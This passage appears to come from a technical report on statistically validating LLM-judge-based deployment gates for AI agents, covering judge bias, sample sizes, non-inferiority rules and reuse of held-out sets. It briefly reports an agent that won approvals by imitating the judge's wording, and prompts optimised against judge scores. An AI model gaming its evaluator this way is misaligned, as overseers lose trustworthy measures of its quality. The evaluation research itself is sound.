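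(1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity) × θ

The reported gap differs from the true gap by the difference between the two versions' net errors. Here the net error is −6 points for the incumbent and +2.5 for the candidate, a difference of 8.5 points, so a true gap of −5 becomes a reported gap of +3.5.

The formula also shows that when both versions succeed about 80% of the time, a judge that is slightly stricter with one version's good answers can distort the gap as much as one that is much more lenient with its bad answers. A difference of less than 4 points in sensitivity moves the gap by 3 points, while it takes a 15-point difference in specificity to do the same.

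The same paper measured this distortion on real responses. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received follow-up prompts, some of which asserted that the thing existed. An automatic scorer that combined rules with an LLM judge flagged responses for made-up claims. It agreed with a reference rater on 92% of 288 responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, although the differences between prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.105).

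A comparison on 300 matched cases gave firmer evidence. One prompt raised the rate of made-up claims by 9.3 points based on the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points based on the reference rater's. Two other comparisons kept their direction, and none reversed. The study shows that a scorer's errors can differ between prompts, but it doesn't establish which labels were right, because the reference rater was also an LLM.

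### From one kind of case to another

Zeloni and colleagues tested how well a judge's accuracy carries over between domains. They used RAGBench, a public collection of questions, source documents and answers from 12 datasets. Two judges scored how well the documents supported each answer in the same 1,200 cases, 100 from each dataset.

AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen good answer a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, reached 0.603, and GPT-4o reached 0.783. The cheap judge's replies were always well formed and its explanations were plausible, so a reader could not tell from its output that it was barely better than chance.

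GPT-4o's AUROC ranged from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on expert questions. With samples of 100, chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 0.15 even if the judge were equally good on every dataset, but the observed spread was 0.263. At the pass mark the gate uses, the Matthews correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.62. A team that validated this judge on one of the best datasets and used it on one of the worst would be relying on verdicts that carry almost no information.

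Both judges are older models, and the reference labels came from LLM annotators that RAGBench's makers had calibrated against people. The accuracy of judges from 2026 also varies between domains. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about equally accurate in grading students' chemistry answers (77.8% and 76.1%), but Gemini was nine points more accurate in grading chatbots' health advice (79.6% versus 70.4%). Wahi's code-quality judge, described earlier, matched the reference labels on 80% of the cases used to tune it but only 51.9% of the full set.

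Accuracy also depends on how hard the cases are. In the exam-marking study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, Claude Sonnet 5 marked 96.2% of all answers correctly but only 57.1% of those classed as ambiguous. The second figure is low partly because the ambiguous answers were ones the judges disagreed on.

A judge's specificity can fall as an agent improves, if the improvement comes mostly from fixing blatant failures. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant failures and 60% of subtle ones. If the incumbent has 30 blatant and 10 subtle failures, the judge's specificity is 86%. If a candidate fixes 20 of the blatant ones, specificity falls to 78%, although the judge hasn't changed. The candidate is better, but using the old error rates would overstate the improvement.

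### Length and style

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described LLM judges' preference for long answers. On average over 60 repetitions of Arawjo's interview-coach simulation, such a preference hid most of the new prompt's real gain. The strength of the preference was an input to the simulation, so the result can't show how strong it is in current judges.

Wahi's contract agent, which won far more approvals by imitating the judge's wording, is a real example of style affecting a judge.

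Extra length doesn't always help, though. The fire-safety judge described earlier often rejected answers for giving more detail than the short official ones, but a judge without a reference may reward the same detail.

Judges can also treat good and bad work differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared LLM judges with trained people on four sets of school essays. On two sets, all 11 judges became harsher relative to people as the essays got better. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth it mostly reversed. Where the pattern holds, judges give too little credit to a candidate that turns good answers into excellent ones.

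### The judge's own model family

A judge may prefer answers from its own model or from related ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked one another's answers. Each judge, including those that gave some of the weakest answers, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Six of the eight models were close in overall quality, so a shift of that size could easily change their order.

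A judge's preference for its own model family is hard to measure because that family's answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of older open-weight models. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so comparing how much each judge favoured its own family over the others made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference for Yi was the same, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

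Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

Other recent studies found little or no such preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern when frontier models graded responses from their own families. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on records of clinical actions with planted errors and found that an apparent family preference disappeared after accounting for the type of error.

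The studies may disagree because the judges with clear preferences were ranking open-ended answers, while those without were checking for defined failures. More specific criteria may leave less room for a judge's preferences to affect its scores. But the studies also used different models, and the Amazon study's prompt was fairly specific, yet Claude Opus 4.8 still scored Claude agents relatively higher than GPT-5.5 did, by 0.75 points out of 7.

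Unequal error matters for a deployment gate even if the judge doesn't favour any model family. If one family tends to make mistakes that the judge misses, the judge will overrate that family's agents. The risk is greatest when the candidate uses a model from a different family than the incumbent. If only a line of the prompt has changed, the judge should overrate both versions by about the same amount, and most of the error will cancel when they are compared.

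### When the judge itself changes

Teams also replace their judges, sometimes because a provider withdraws the old model. Sunkavalli examined five judge version changes on 977 Brazilian exam essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. All five changed how strict the judge was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Four of the five also changed how much the judge agreed with people.

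A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't measure how strictly it grades. The 12 judges in the study had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points.

If the new judge scores both versions of an agent, an equal shift in every score doesn't affect the comparison. The shift still matters if the team uses a fixed pass mark or compares the candidate's score from the new judge with the incumbent's score from the old judge.

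Updating a judge can shift its scores or leave it unable to tell most submissions apart. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed between versions. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so reading them wouldn't have exposed the fault. The same version could still tell good work from bad on code reviews.

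They recommend having both judges score a fixed set of outputs before switching, which took about 200 calls in their tests, and checking for three problems in this order:

| Problem | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores no longer distinguish outputs | More than half of the outputs get the same score, or good and bad ones barely differ | Do not use the new judge |
| The order of outputs has changed | Outputs swap places more than when the same judge scores them twice | Rescore everything or keep the old judge |
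| All scores have moved up or down | The order is mostly intact | Adjust the scores using the fixed set |

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of judges. For one pair, the test correctly showed that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. But the test underestimated the shift, putting it at 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 on a larger set of proposals.

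### Several judges with the same weakness

Using several judges works well if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one judge.

Real judges seem closer to the second case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. On 84 of Jev's most confident wrong verdicts, the LLM judges repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For a second such model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. No panel of judges was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

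Some of those shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev errors that had several ratings. But agreement between judges from different companies is weak evidence that the judges are right.

Using a panel of judges can help a little. In the clinical study, six judges combined scored about 0.85 at telling faulty records from sound ones, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's make-up also matters, changing 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a panel balanced between model families.

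In the worked example, a majority vote doesn't correct the ranking even if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose three judges all have a specificity of 0.6 on the candidate and 0.9 on the incumbent, with a sensitivity of 0.9 on both. By majority vote, the candidate scores 81.7% and the incumbent 78.3%, so the worse version still ranks higher. Voting removes much of the random error, but all three judges accept wrong answers more often from the candidate than from the incumbent.

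### Which changes the corrections survive

The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the agent's success rate changes, but not when the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes. Lee and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that these two rates stay the same, because a team normally uses the same judge and prompt for the labelled runs and the new ones. But the same judge can still err more often on new kinds of output.

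Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can fail after either change if its labels come from older runs. Labeling a random sample of the candidate's own runs avoids both problems.

A third method uses the share of the judge's pass verdicts, and of its fail verdicts, that are correct. These shares also depend on how common actual failures are. In the clinical study, 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of records had a fault, and 63% would be correct if 5% did.

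Applied to the worked example, the corrections give these results on average:

| Method | Incumbent | Candidate | Candidate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| Raw judge scores | 74% | 77.5% | +3.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from the incumbent | 80% | 84.4% | +4.4 |
| PPI, labels from the incumbent | 80% | 83.5% | +3.5 |
| Either method, labels from each version's own runs | 80% | 75% | −5 |

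With old error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction makes the mistake larger, because it divides the false lead by 0.8 just as it would a real one. The team ends up with a larger lead that also looks more rigorous.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the correction could allow error rates to depend on other traits, such as an answer's length, so a team could use separate rates for long and short answers. This works only for traits the team thought to measure. When the Amazon researchers tried to adjust scores by customer type, the adjustment failed on a type left out of the fitting.

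### Comparing the remedies

Labelling some of each version's own outputs is the only remedy that works whatever causes the judge's error rate to differ between versions. The team doesn't need to know whether the judge overrates long answers or a certain model family.

However, the minimum of 30 labels per version that Arawjo recommends would not reliably reveal the problem in the worked example. With that many labels, if the judge's errors on the two versions are unrelated, the measured distortion has a standard error of about 9.5 points, which is larger than the 8.5-point distortion. To detect the distortion four times out of five, people would have to label both versions' runs on about 290 cases.

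A quicker first check is to read only runs that the judge passed. In the example, about 13% of the candidate's passes are actually failures, compared with 3% of the incumbent's. A reader who checked 50 passes from each version would find about six failures from the candidate and one from the incumbent. This check would miss a judge that wrongly rejects one version's good answers, so the team should also read some rejected runs.

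Using a judge from a different model family than either version costs almost nothing extra and should reduce any preference for the judge's own family. It does little to stop judges from favoring longer answers, accepting persuasive errors or making the same mistakes as each other. A second judge is most useful when it reverses the first judge's result, because a person should then review the candidate. The team learns little if the two judges agree.

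The third remedy is to validate the judge again after certain changes. Zeloni and colleagues do this when the domain, judge model, rubric or pass mark changes. This leaves a serious gap, because a new candidate doesn't trigger revalidation even if it uses a different model and writes twice as much. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* also treats changes to the models and prompts under test as triggers. For a deployment gate, sensible triggers would include a new model family, a large change in typical output length, a new kind of failure and any prompt that an optimiser tuned using the judge's scores.

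Rescoring stored outputs is a good way to detect a change in the judge. With 20 fixed essays, Sunkavalli could reliably detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change required about 100 essays. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores then removed the average shift. But rescoring stored outputs can't show that a judge is wrong about a new candidate, because the new candidate didn't produce any of them.

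Most teams can reasonably reuse old error rates for small prompt edits and label new outputs when a trigger applies. But there is little evidence that small edits are safe. In the benchmark described earlier, Ameur and colleagues found that reusing error rates led to large biases, but they compared four different agents rather than successive versions of one.

### An experiment that would settle the question

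Researchers could test a judge on successive versions of one agent, with real changes including small prompt edits, new models from the same and other families, and prompts optimised against the judge. They would run every version on the same cases, check the end states with code, and hide the results from the judge. They could then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version, and count how often a deployment decision based on the judge's error rates on the previous version differs from one based on the verified results.

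The experiment would have to be large. Detecting a 10-point difference in how often the judge accepts failures takes about 292 failures per version, according to the planning calculation in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. An agent that fails 20% of the time would need about 1,460 runs to produce that many. Those runs would also contain about 1,170 successes, enough to detect a difference of about 3.5 points in the judge's sensitivity (how often it accepts successes). If two people each spent five minutes reading every run, they would need more than 240 hours in total per version, so code should supply most of the labels. People would still have to label a smaller sample for qualities such as clarity, where the judge's errors may follow a different pattern.

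The Amazon study has part of this design, but only about 150 conversations per configuration, and most of its agents use different models. If a larger experiment found that the judge's error rates changed little after prompt edits but substantially after model swaps, teams could safely reuse their labels after prompt edits and spend their labelling budget on model swaps.

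## Can a reference set of ordinary size show that a candidate is worse?

In the running example, the incumbent passed 170 of 200 cases and the candidate passed 164. Even if every verdict is correct, the 3-percentage-point drop could be luck, because the 200 cases are only a sample of what users might ask, and an agent can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next.

### What 30 changed cases can show

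The candidate gained 12 cases and lost 18. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 30 changed cases would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The sign test gives the probability of at least 18 losses under that assumption, which is 18%. By the usual 5% standard, this isn't evidence of a regression. Meeting that standard would have taken 20 losses and 10 gains, an observed drop of 5 points.

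A confidence interval is more useful for the decision, because it shows how large the drop could be. The standard error of the change is:

√[(gains + losses) − (gains − losses)² / cases] / cases

The standard error here is √(30 − 36/200) / 200, or about 2.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from −8.4 to +2.4 points. The candidate could be slightly better than the incumbent or much worse, so it is a mistake to read "not significant" as "no worse".

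Pairing has already narrowed the interval, which would have run from −10.3 to +4.3 if the team had treated the two scores as results from separate samples.

### How many cases it takes

A team can work out before a test what its reference set is able to detect. It chooses the smallest drop that would matter, the risk of a false alarm (5% here, counting only drops) and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real drop of that size (80% here). These two choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 on the normal curve. If each version runs on its own cases, with true pass rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed is:

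cases per version = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / drop²

If both versions run on the same cases, it is:

cases = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (share of cases that change − drop²) / drop²

For a fall from 85% to 80%, the first formula gives 6.18 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 710 cases. If 15% of cases change, as in the running example, the second gives 6.18 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 365.

| True drop from 85% | Separate cases, per version | Same cases, 15% changing |
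|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 195 | 87 |
| 5 points | 710 | 365 |
| 3 points | 1,890 | 1,025 |
| 2 points | 4,150 | 2,310 |
| 1 point | 16,200 | 9,270 |

(The 2,400 live conversations mentioned earlier for a 3-point drop come from a test that looks for changes in both directions.)

With 200 shared cases, a team can reliably detect a drop of 6.7 points or more, and with 50 cases, a drop of about 13 points or more. A small set can therefore catch a broken agent but will often miss one that is only slightly worse. Detecting a given drop takes fewer cases when the edit changes fewer results. If a small prompt edit changes the result on only 8% of cases, about 190 cases are enough to detect a 5-point drop.

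Real comparisons show a similar benefit from pairing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the size shown on the leaderboard with 80% power. Kotawala also warns against estimating the paired sample size by multiplying the result from an unpaired calculator by 1 minus the correlation between the two models' results. For three of the five formulas and tools examined, this gives half the right number, such as 515 cases where 1,028 are needed.

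It is harder to show that a candidate is worse when agents do hard, expensive tasks, because the test sets are small. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), 21.4% of one agent's reports met experts' acceptance criteria, compared with 9.5% for each of the other two agents. On the 70 prompts with grades for all three agents, a paired test detected no difference between any two of them.

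### What an imperfect judge adds

As in the previous section, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% shrinks a true drop of 5 points to 4. It also adds changed cases of its own. The share of cases that appear to change rises from 15% to about 28%, if the judge's mistakes on the two versions are unrelated. Putting those figures into the paired formula gives:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases needed to detect a true 5-point drop |
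|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 365 |
| 95% | 95% | 655 |
| 90% | 90% | 1,060 |
| 90% | 70% | 1,890 |

Even a judge that is right 95% of the time nearly doubles the number of cases needed. The increase is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both versions' runs of a case, because those mistakes cancel. If the judge is more lenient with one version than the other, extra cases only make the team more confident in a wrong answer.

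### Who has to prove what

The data often can't show whether the candidate is worse, so the result depends on how the rule handles inconclusive data. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish three rules. The first uses only the observed drop. The second promotes the candidate unless the data show that it is worse by more than the tolerance. The third and strictest, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, promotes the candidate only if the data rule out a drop that large.

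In the running example, the tolerance is 3 points and the margin of error for a one-sided 5% test is 1.645 × 2.7, or about 4.5 points. The last two columns give approximate chances of promotion with 200 shared cases, 15% of them changing:

| Rule: promote if | Running example | Candidate truly 5 points worse | Candidate equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed drop is at most 3 | 3.0: promote | 25% | 90% |
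| Observed drop minus 4.5 is at most 3 | −1.5: promote | 80% | over 99% |
| Observed drop plus 4.5 is at most 3 | 7.5: do not promote | 1% | 30% |

The middle rule is the most dangerous of the three, although its significance test makes it sound rigorous. It also rewards poor testing, because running fewer cases widens the margin of error and makes it easier for a bad candidate to pass.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate slightly beyond the tolerance, with 512 cases. The observed-drop rule released it 41% of the time, the rule that needs proof of harm 93%, and the non-inferiority rule 3%. They then divided the evaluation into 32 groups of 512 cases, with the candidate too weak in just one group. The rule that needs proof of harm released it 99.7% of the time, because a team running 32 tests normally demands stronger evidence from each to avoid false alarms, which makes real harm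 harder to prove. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction, because the candidate has to pass in every group, and its release rate stayed at 3%.

The drawback of the strict rule is that good candidates fail it too. To pass in the running example, the candidate would have had to win at least 17 of the 30 changed cases, so it would have had to look better than the incumbent to be accepted as not much worse. In a group of 40 critical cases with the same share of changed cases, it would have to look about 7 points better.

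When Zhang and colleagues applied their strict gate to real models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the incumbent in every run, including runs where the new models were slightly more accurate on average. The gate had about 36 test images per digit and used a very cautious bound, which required a candidate to beat the incumbent by about 38 percentage points on every digit. The incumbent was already right 95% of the time, so no candidate could have passed, and the team could have known this before running any cases.

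A candidate can pass the strict rule on a larger set, but even several hundred tasks may be too few. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 542 shared tasks to test whether compressing coding models lowered their scores by more than 3 points. Of the three model sizes with adjusted results, one passed clearly and two narrowly missed the 5% level (p = 0.051). The 3-point margin was chosen after the results were in, which weakens even the clear pass.

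*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated a still stricter gate for automatic changes to a credit-screening system. A change had to produce a statistically significant improvement and break no more than 0.5% of the cases the system already handled correctly. The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the admitted changes increased errors on held-out cases. When the simulation accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work, it admitted 309 harmful ones. But in the hardest setting, the 0.5% limit blocked the correct repair in half the runs. The gate had about 8,000 labelled cases, and the simulation used no language models, so its results are weak evidence of what a team with 200 cases can expect.

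Most releases should use the strict rule, with a tolerance that the set can support. If the versions are equally good and 15% of cases change, ruling out a 5-point drop with 80% power takes about 370 cases, and ruling out a 3-point drop takes about 1,030. A team with 200 cases should either accept a wider tolerance or treat its gate as a screen for large failures. The observed-drop rule makes more sense when the team can't keep the incumbent, for instance because its provider is withdrawing the model, and has to choose a replacement using the best estimate it has.

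In the running example, the incumbent is still available and nothing suggests that the candidate is better, so the gate should not have promoted the candidate. If the candidate has some other advantage, the team could run both versions on several hundred new cases, or have a person decide whether that advantage is worth a possible loss of up to 8 points.

### A verdict of "inconclusive"

A rule can also admit openly that the evidence is too thin. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, an open-source testing framework, replaces pass and fail with three verdicts. The software calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's pass rate and compares it with the required rate:

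- **Pass**, if the whole interval is at or above the required rate.
- **Fail**, if the whole interval is below it.
- **Inconclusive**, if the interval includes it.

Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the lower end of the interval is about 79%, and after 100 it is 83%, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end just reaches 85% and the agent passes.

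When comparing two versions, AgentAssay fails the candidate if the drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team has set. It passes the candidate if the drop is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop of that minimum size. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The power requirement makes this safer than promoting any candidate that isn't significantly worse. If the team requires 90% power to detect a 5-point drop, a candidate that is 5 points worse can pass at most about one time in ten. The running example is inconclusive because 200 cases give far too little power.

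Inconclusive results require more runs, and agent runs can be expensive. In Bhardwaj's example, one regression check runs 50 scenarios 100 times each, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 a run.

AgentAssay therefore offers a sequential test, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a 90% success rate is acceptable and 80% is not, and we accept a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. The software keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each success subtracts 0.118 and each failure adds 0.693. The agent passes when the total falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. Twenty successes in a row from the start are enough to pass, and each failure cancels about six successes. If the true rate is 80% or 90%, the test needs just over 50 runs on average by Wald's formulas, about half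 as many as a test of fixed size.

Bhardwaj reports a larger saving of 78%, with tests stopping after 22 runs instead of 100. But the experiment used short tasks and four models, every run succeeded, and no version got worse. The 78% is therefore the saving for an agent that never fails, which is the test's best case. An agent near the borderline would need many more runs.

In the framework's other headline result, Bhardwaj reports that comparing "behavioural fingerprints", built from details such as the number of steps and tokens, had 86% power where pass/fail tests had none. The pass/fail tests had none because the pass rate had not dropped. The fingerprints detected a change in behaviour, which can help a team decide where to look. That change doesn't show that the candidate is worse, because a candidate that uses fewer steps may be better. The reported saving of 100% comes from analysing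 old recordings, which a new candidate does not have.

A team that uses a sequential test on a reference set should run the cases in random order. If the easy cases come first, the candidate could pass before the test reaches the hard ones. Checking an ordinary significance test after every case and stopping at the first significant result can't replace a sequential test, because it produces far more false alarms than the stated 5%. Testing many candidates on one set causes a related problem, even if each test is sound.

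### AGO's probability of a regression

The AGO gate expresses the uncertainty as a probability instead. For each stratum, it first treats every pass rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then updates this with the results. After *k* passes in *n* cases, a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution describes how plausible each pass rate is. The software repeatedly draws random pass rates for both versions from these distributions and combines each version's rates using the stratum weights. The regression risk is the share of draws in which the candidate's combined rate is more than 3 points below the incumbent's.

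More data wouldn't necessarily change the running example's risk of just under 0.5. Whenever the observed drop equals the tolerated drop, the true drop is about as likely to be above the tolerated level as below it, whether the set has 200 cases or 20,000.

This explains why AGO's default profile did no better than the simple rule in parts of the earlier simulation. Its review limit of 0.5 is nearly the same as checking whether the observed drop exceeds 3 points. With 200 cases, the strict profile's limit of 0.4 works much like a simple rule that allows a drop of 2 points, which fits the modest gain Zeloni and colleagues found.

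The strict profile's results across set sizes show how little a larger set helps against bad candidates:

| Cases | Promoted, 5 points worse | Promoted, unchanged | Promoted, 5 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.0% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 34.5% | 60.7% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 70.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

Increasing the reference set from 20 cases to 200 mostly helps good candidates pass, and the gate still promotes more than a fifth of the bad ones. A team that wants real protection would have to set the limit far lower. A limit of 0.05 would make the rule similar to a non-inferiority test and would require the extra reviews that such a test needs.

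The simulation assumed a perfect judge, so a real gate would do worse. It also drew separate cases for the two versions, and AGO's formula ignores pairing too. Zeloni and colleagues list a paired version as future work. They defend the unpaired formula as cautious because it exaggerates the uncertainty and sends more candidates to review, but it also discards information the team has already collected.

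### Running each case several times

An agent's results vary from run to run, sometimes widely. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reset the software to the same state before each run, yet one agent's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of programming tasks. Scores from a single pass differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked, and they varied even at temperature 0.

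One run per case also can't show whether an agent is consistent, which is what pass^k measures. If a case has *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With five successes in six runs, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the success rate to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average when *n* is small. The team then averages the estimates over all cases.

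An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every case has a pass^4 of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of cases and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate but a pass^4 of 90%. Real models fall in between. Kelly and colleagues ran each of the 544 simple puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam* six times. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 91.2% per attempt and had a pass^4 of 87.8%, well above the 69% it would have had if it were equally likely to fail every puzzle.

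Opus 5.5's score fell much further when the test also varied the wording. The puzzles come in families of four close variants, and it would solve all four variants four times each in only 63.0% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, would do so in 92.4%. An agent can therefore pass a case every time and still fail when a customer words the same request slightly differently. These were single replies without tools, and longer agent runs have more chances to go wrong.

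Extra runs don't replace extra cases, however. Repeating a case averages out the luck of individual runs, but the team still has the same 200 requests, which may happen to suit one version. Suppose that half of the variation in the running example comes from differences between cases and half from luck in individual runs. These are the standard errors for the change in the pass rate:

| Cases | Runs per case | Total runs per version | Standard error |
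|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.2 points |

For the same number of runs, adding new cases helps much more than repeating old ones. But new cases need new answers or rubrics, while a repeat needs only computing time, so a few repeats may still be worthwhile. Repeats help most when results are very erratic. Jarmak compared two configurations on five coding tasks. After a single run of each, one configuration led by 0.054 on average and by 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each, the average lead shrank to 0.0035, and the lead on that task disappeared.

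A team needs repeats in one situation, when the set lists every critical workflow instead of sampling from a wider range of requests. The team then only wants to know how reliably the candidate handles those workflows, and more runs measure that directly.

### Cases that resemble one another

The calculations so far treat the cases as independent, but many reference sets contain groups of similar cases, such as four versions of one refund request or ten questions about one document. If the candidate misreads the refund policy, it may fail all four versions, so the four failures provide little more information than one would.

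*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the standard remedy, clustered standard errors, into language-model testing. The team treats each group as the unit, for example by drawing random samples of whole groups to calculate a confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies the same correction to repeated runs, because counting five runs of 200 cases as 1,000 independent results understates the margin of error. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors from typical evaluation software to be 40% to 60% too small.

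A simple formula shows the size of the effect. With groups of *m* cases and a correlation *r* between results in the same group, the number of cases is worth only:

cases / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation within a family of puzzles was 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models, so the 544 puzzles gave about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. If the running example's 200 cases were 50 requests in four versions each, and the changes for versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to run from −9.8 to +3.8 points.

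Large groups of similar questions reduce a test's power more than small ones do. Kotawala compared each of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with the model ranked just below it. When the questions were treated as independent, four of the nine comparisons lacked the power to detect the displayed gap. Allowing for similarities between questions in the same subject raised this to six.

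Variants are still worth writing because they reveal the inconsistency described above. But a team that needs a narrower interval should add new kinds of request before adding more variants of the old ones.

### Failures too rare to count

A pass rate on a few hundred cases can't rule out a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations. If an agent fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the rule of three. After 200 cases without a leak of personal data, the true rate could still be 1.5%, or 150 leaks in 10,000 conversations. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a team would need about 3,000 cases without a leak.

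If an LLM judge catches only 70% of the leaks, the limit rises to 3 / (0.7 × *n*), or 2.1% for 200 cases.

Cases written to provoke the leak, like the 50 suggested earlier, can do much better. An agent that resists all 50 attempts could still fail on almost 6% of such attempts. But if only one conversation in a thousand contains one, these attempts would cause leaks in fewer than one conversation in 17,000. The weak point of this estimate is the assumption that the 50 attempts resemble the ones real users will make.

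Significance tests are the wrong tool for judging a severe failure. If the candidate leaks data in one case of 200 and the incumbent in none, the sign test has only one changed case and gives a p-value of 0.5. The leak still proves that the candidate can leak data. Once someone has checked the record and confirmed the leak, the gate should block the release regardless of the candidate's average score.

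## Does a held-out set stay valid when it is used again and again?

The tests in the previous section assume that nobody used the held-out cases to choose or design the candidate. A team that releases every week tests about 50 candidates a year on the same 200 cases, and designs most of them knowing how the earlier ones scored.

### Three sources of false promotion

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three ways in which repeated testing leads to false promotions.

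Choosing the best of several candidates on the same held-out set can make the winner look better than it is. Suppose a developer writes eight prompts that are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and each changes the result on 15% of the 200 cases. Each prompt's score will typically differ from the incumbent's by about 2.7 percentage points by chance. If these differences are independent, the best of the eight will look about 4 points better than the incumbent on average.

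Repeated testing also makes a false promotion more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate promotes, on average, one in 20 of the candidates that are no better than the current agent. After 20 such candidates, the chance of at least one false promotion is 64%.

The third is using earlier results on the same set to design new candidates. Suppose an optimiser tries 32 rewordings of a prompt, none of which makes a difference to users on average. Each rewording changes the result on a different four held-out cases, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. On average, ten of the 32 rewordings gain more cases than they lose. The optimiser combines those ten into one prompt, which gains about 32 cases and loses 8, an apparent improvement of 12 points. By the sign test, a result this good would occur by chance about once in 11,000 tries, so it would remain significant after correction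 for all 33 tests, even though the improvement would disappear on new cases.

The first two problems would exist even if the team used new cases every time, and standard corrections for the number of tests deal with them. The third comes from reusing the cases, and those corrections don't remove it.

### Counting what a developer could have learned

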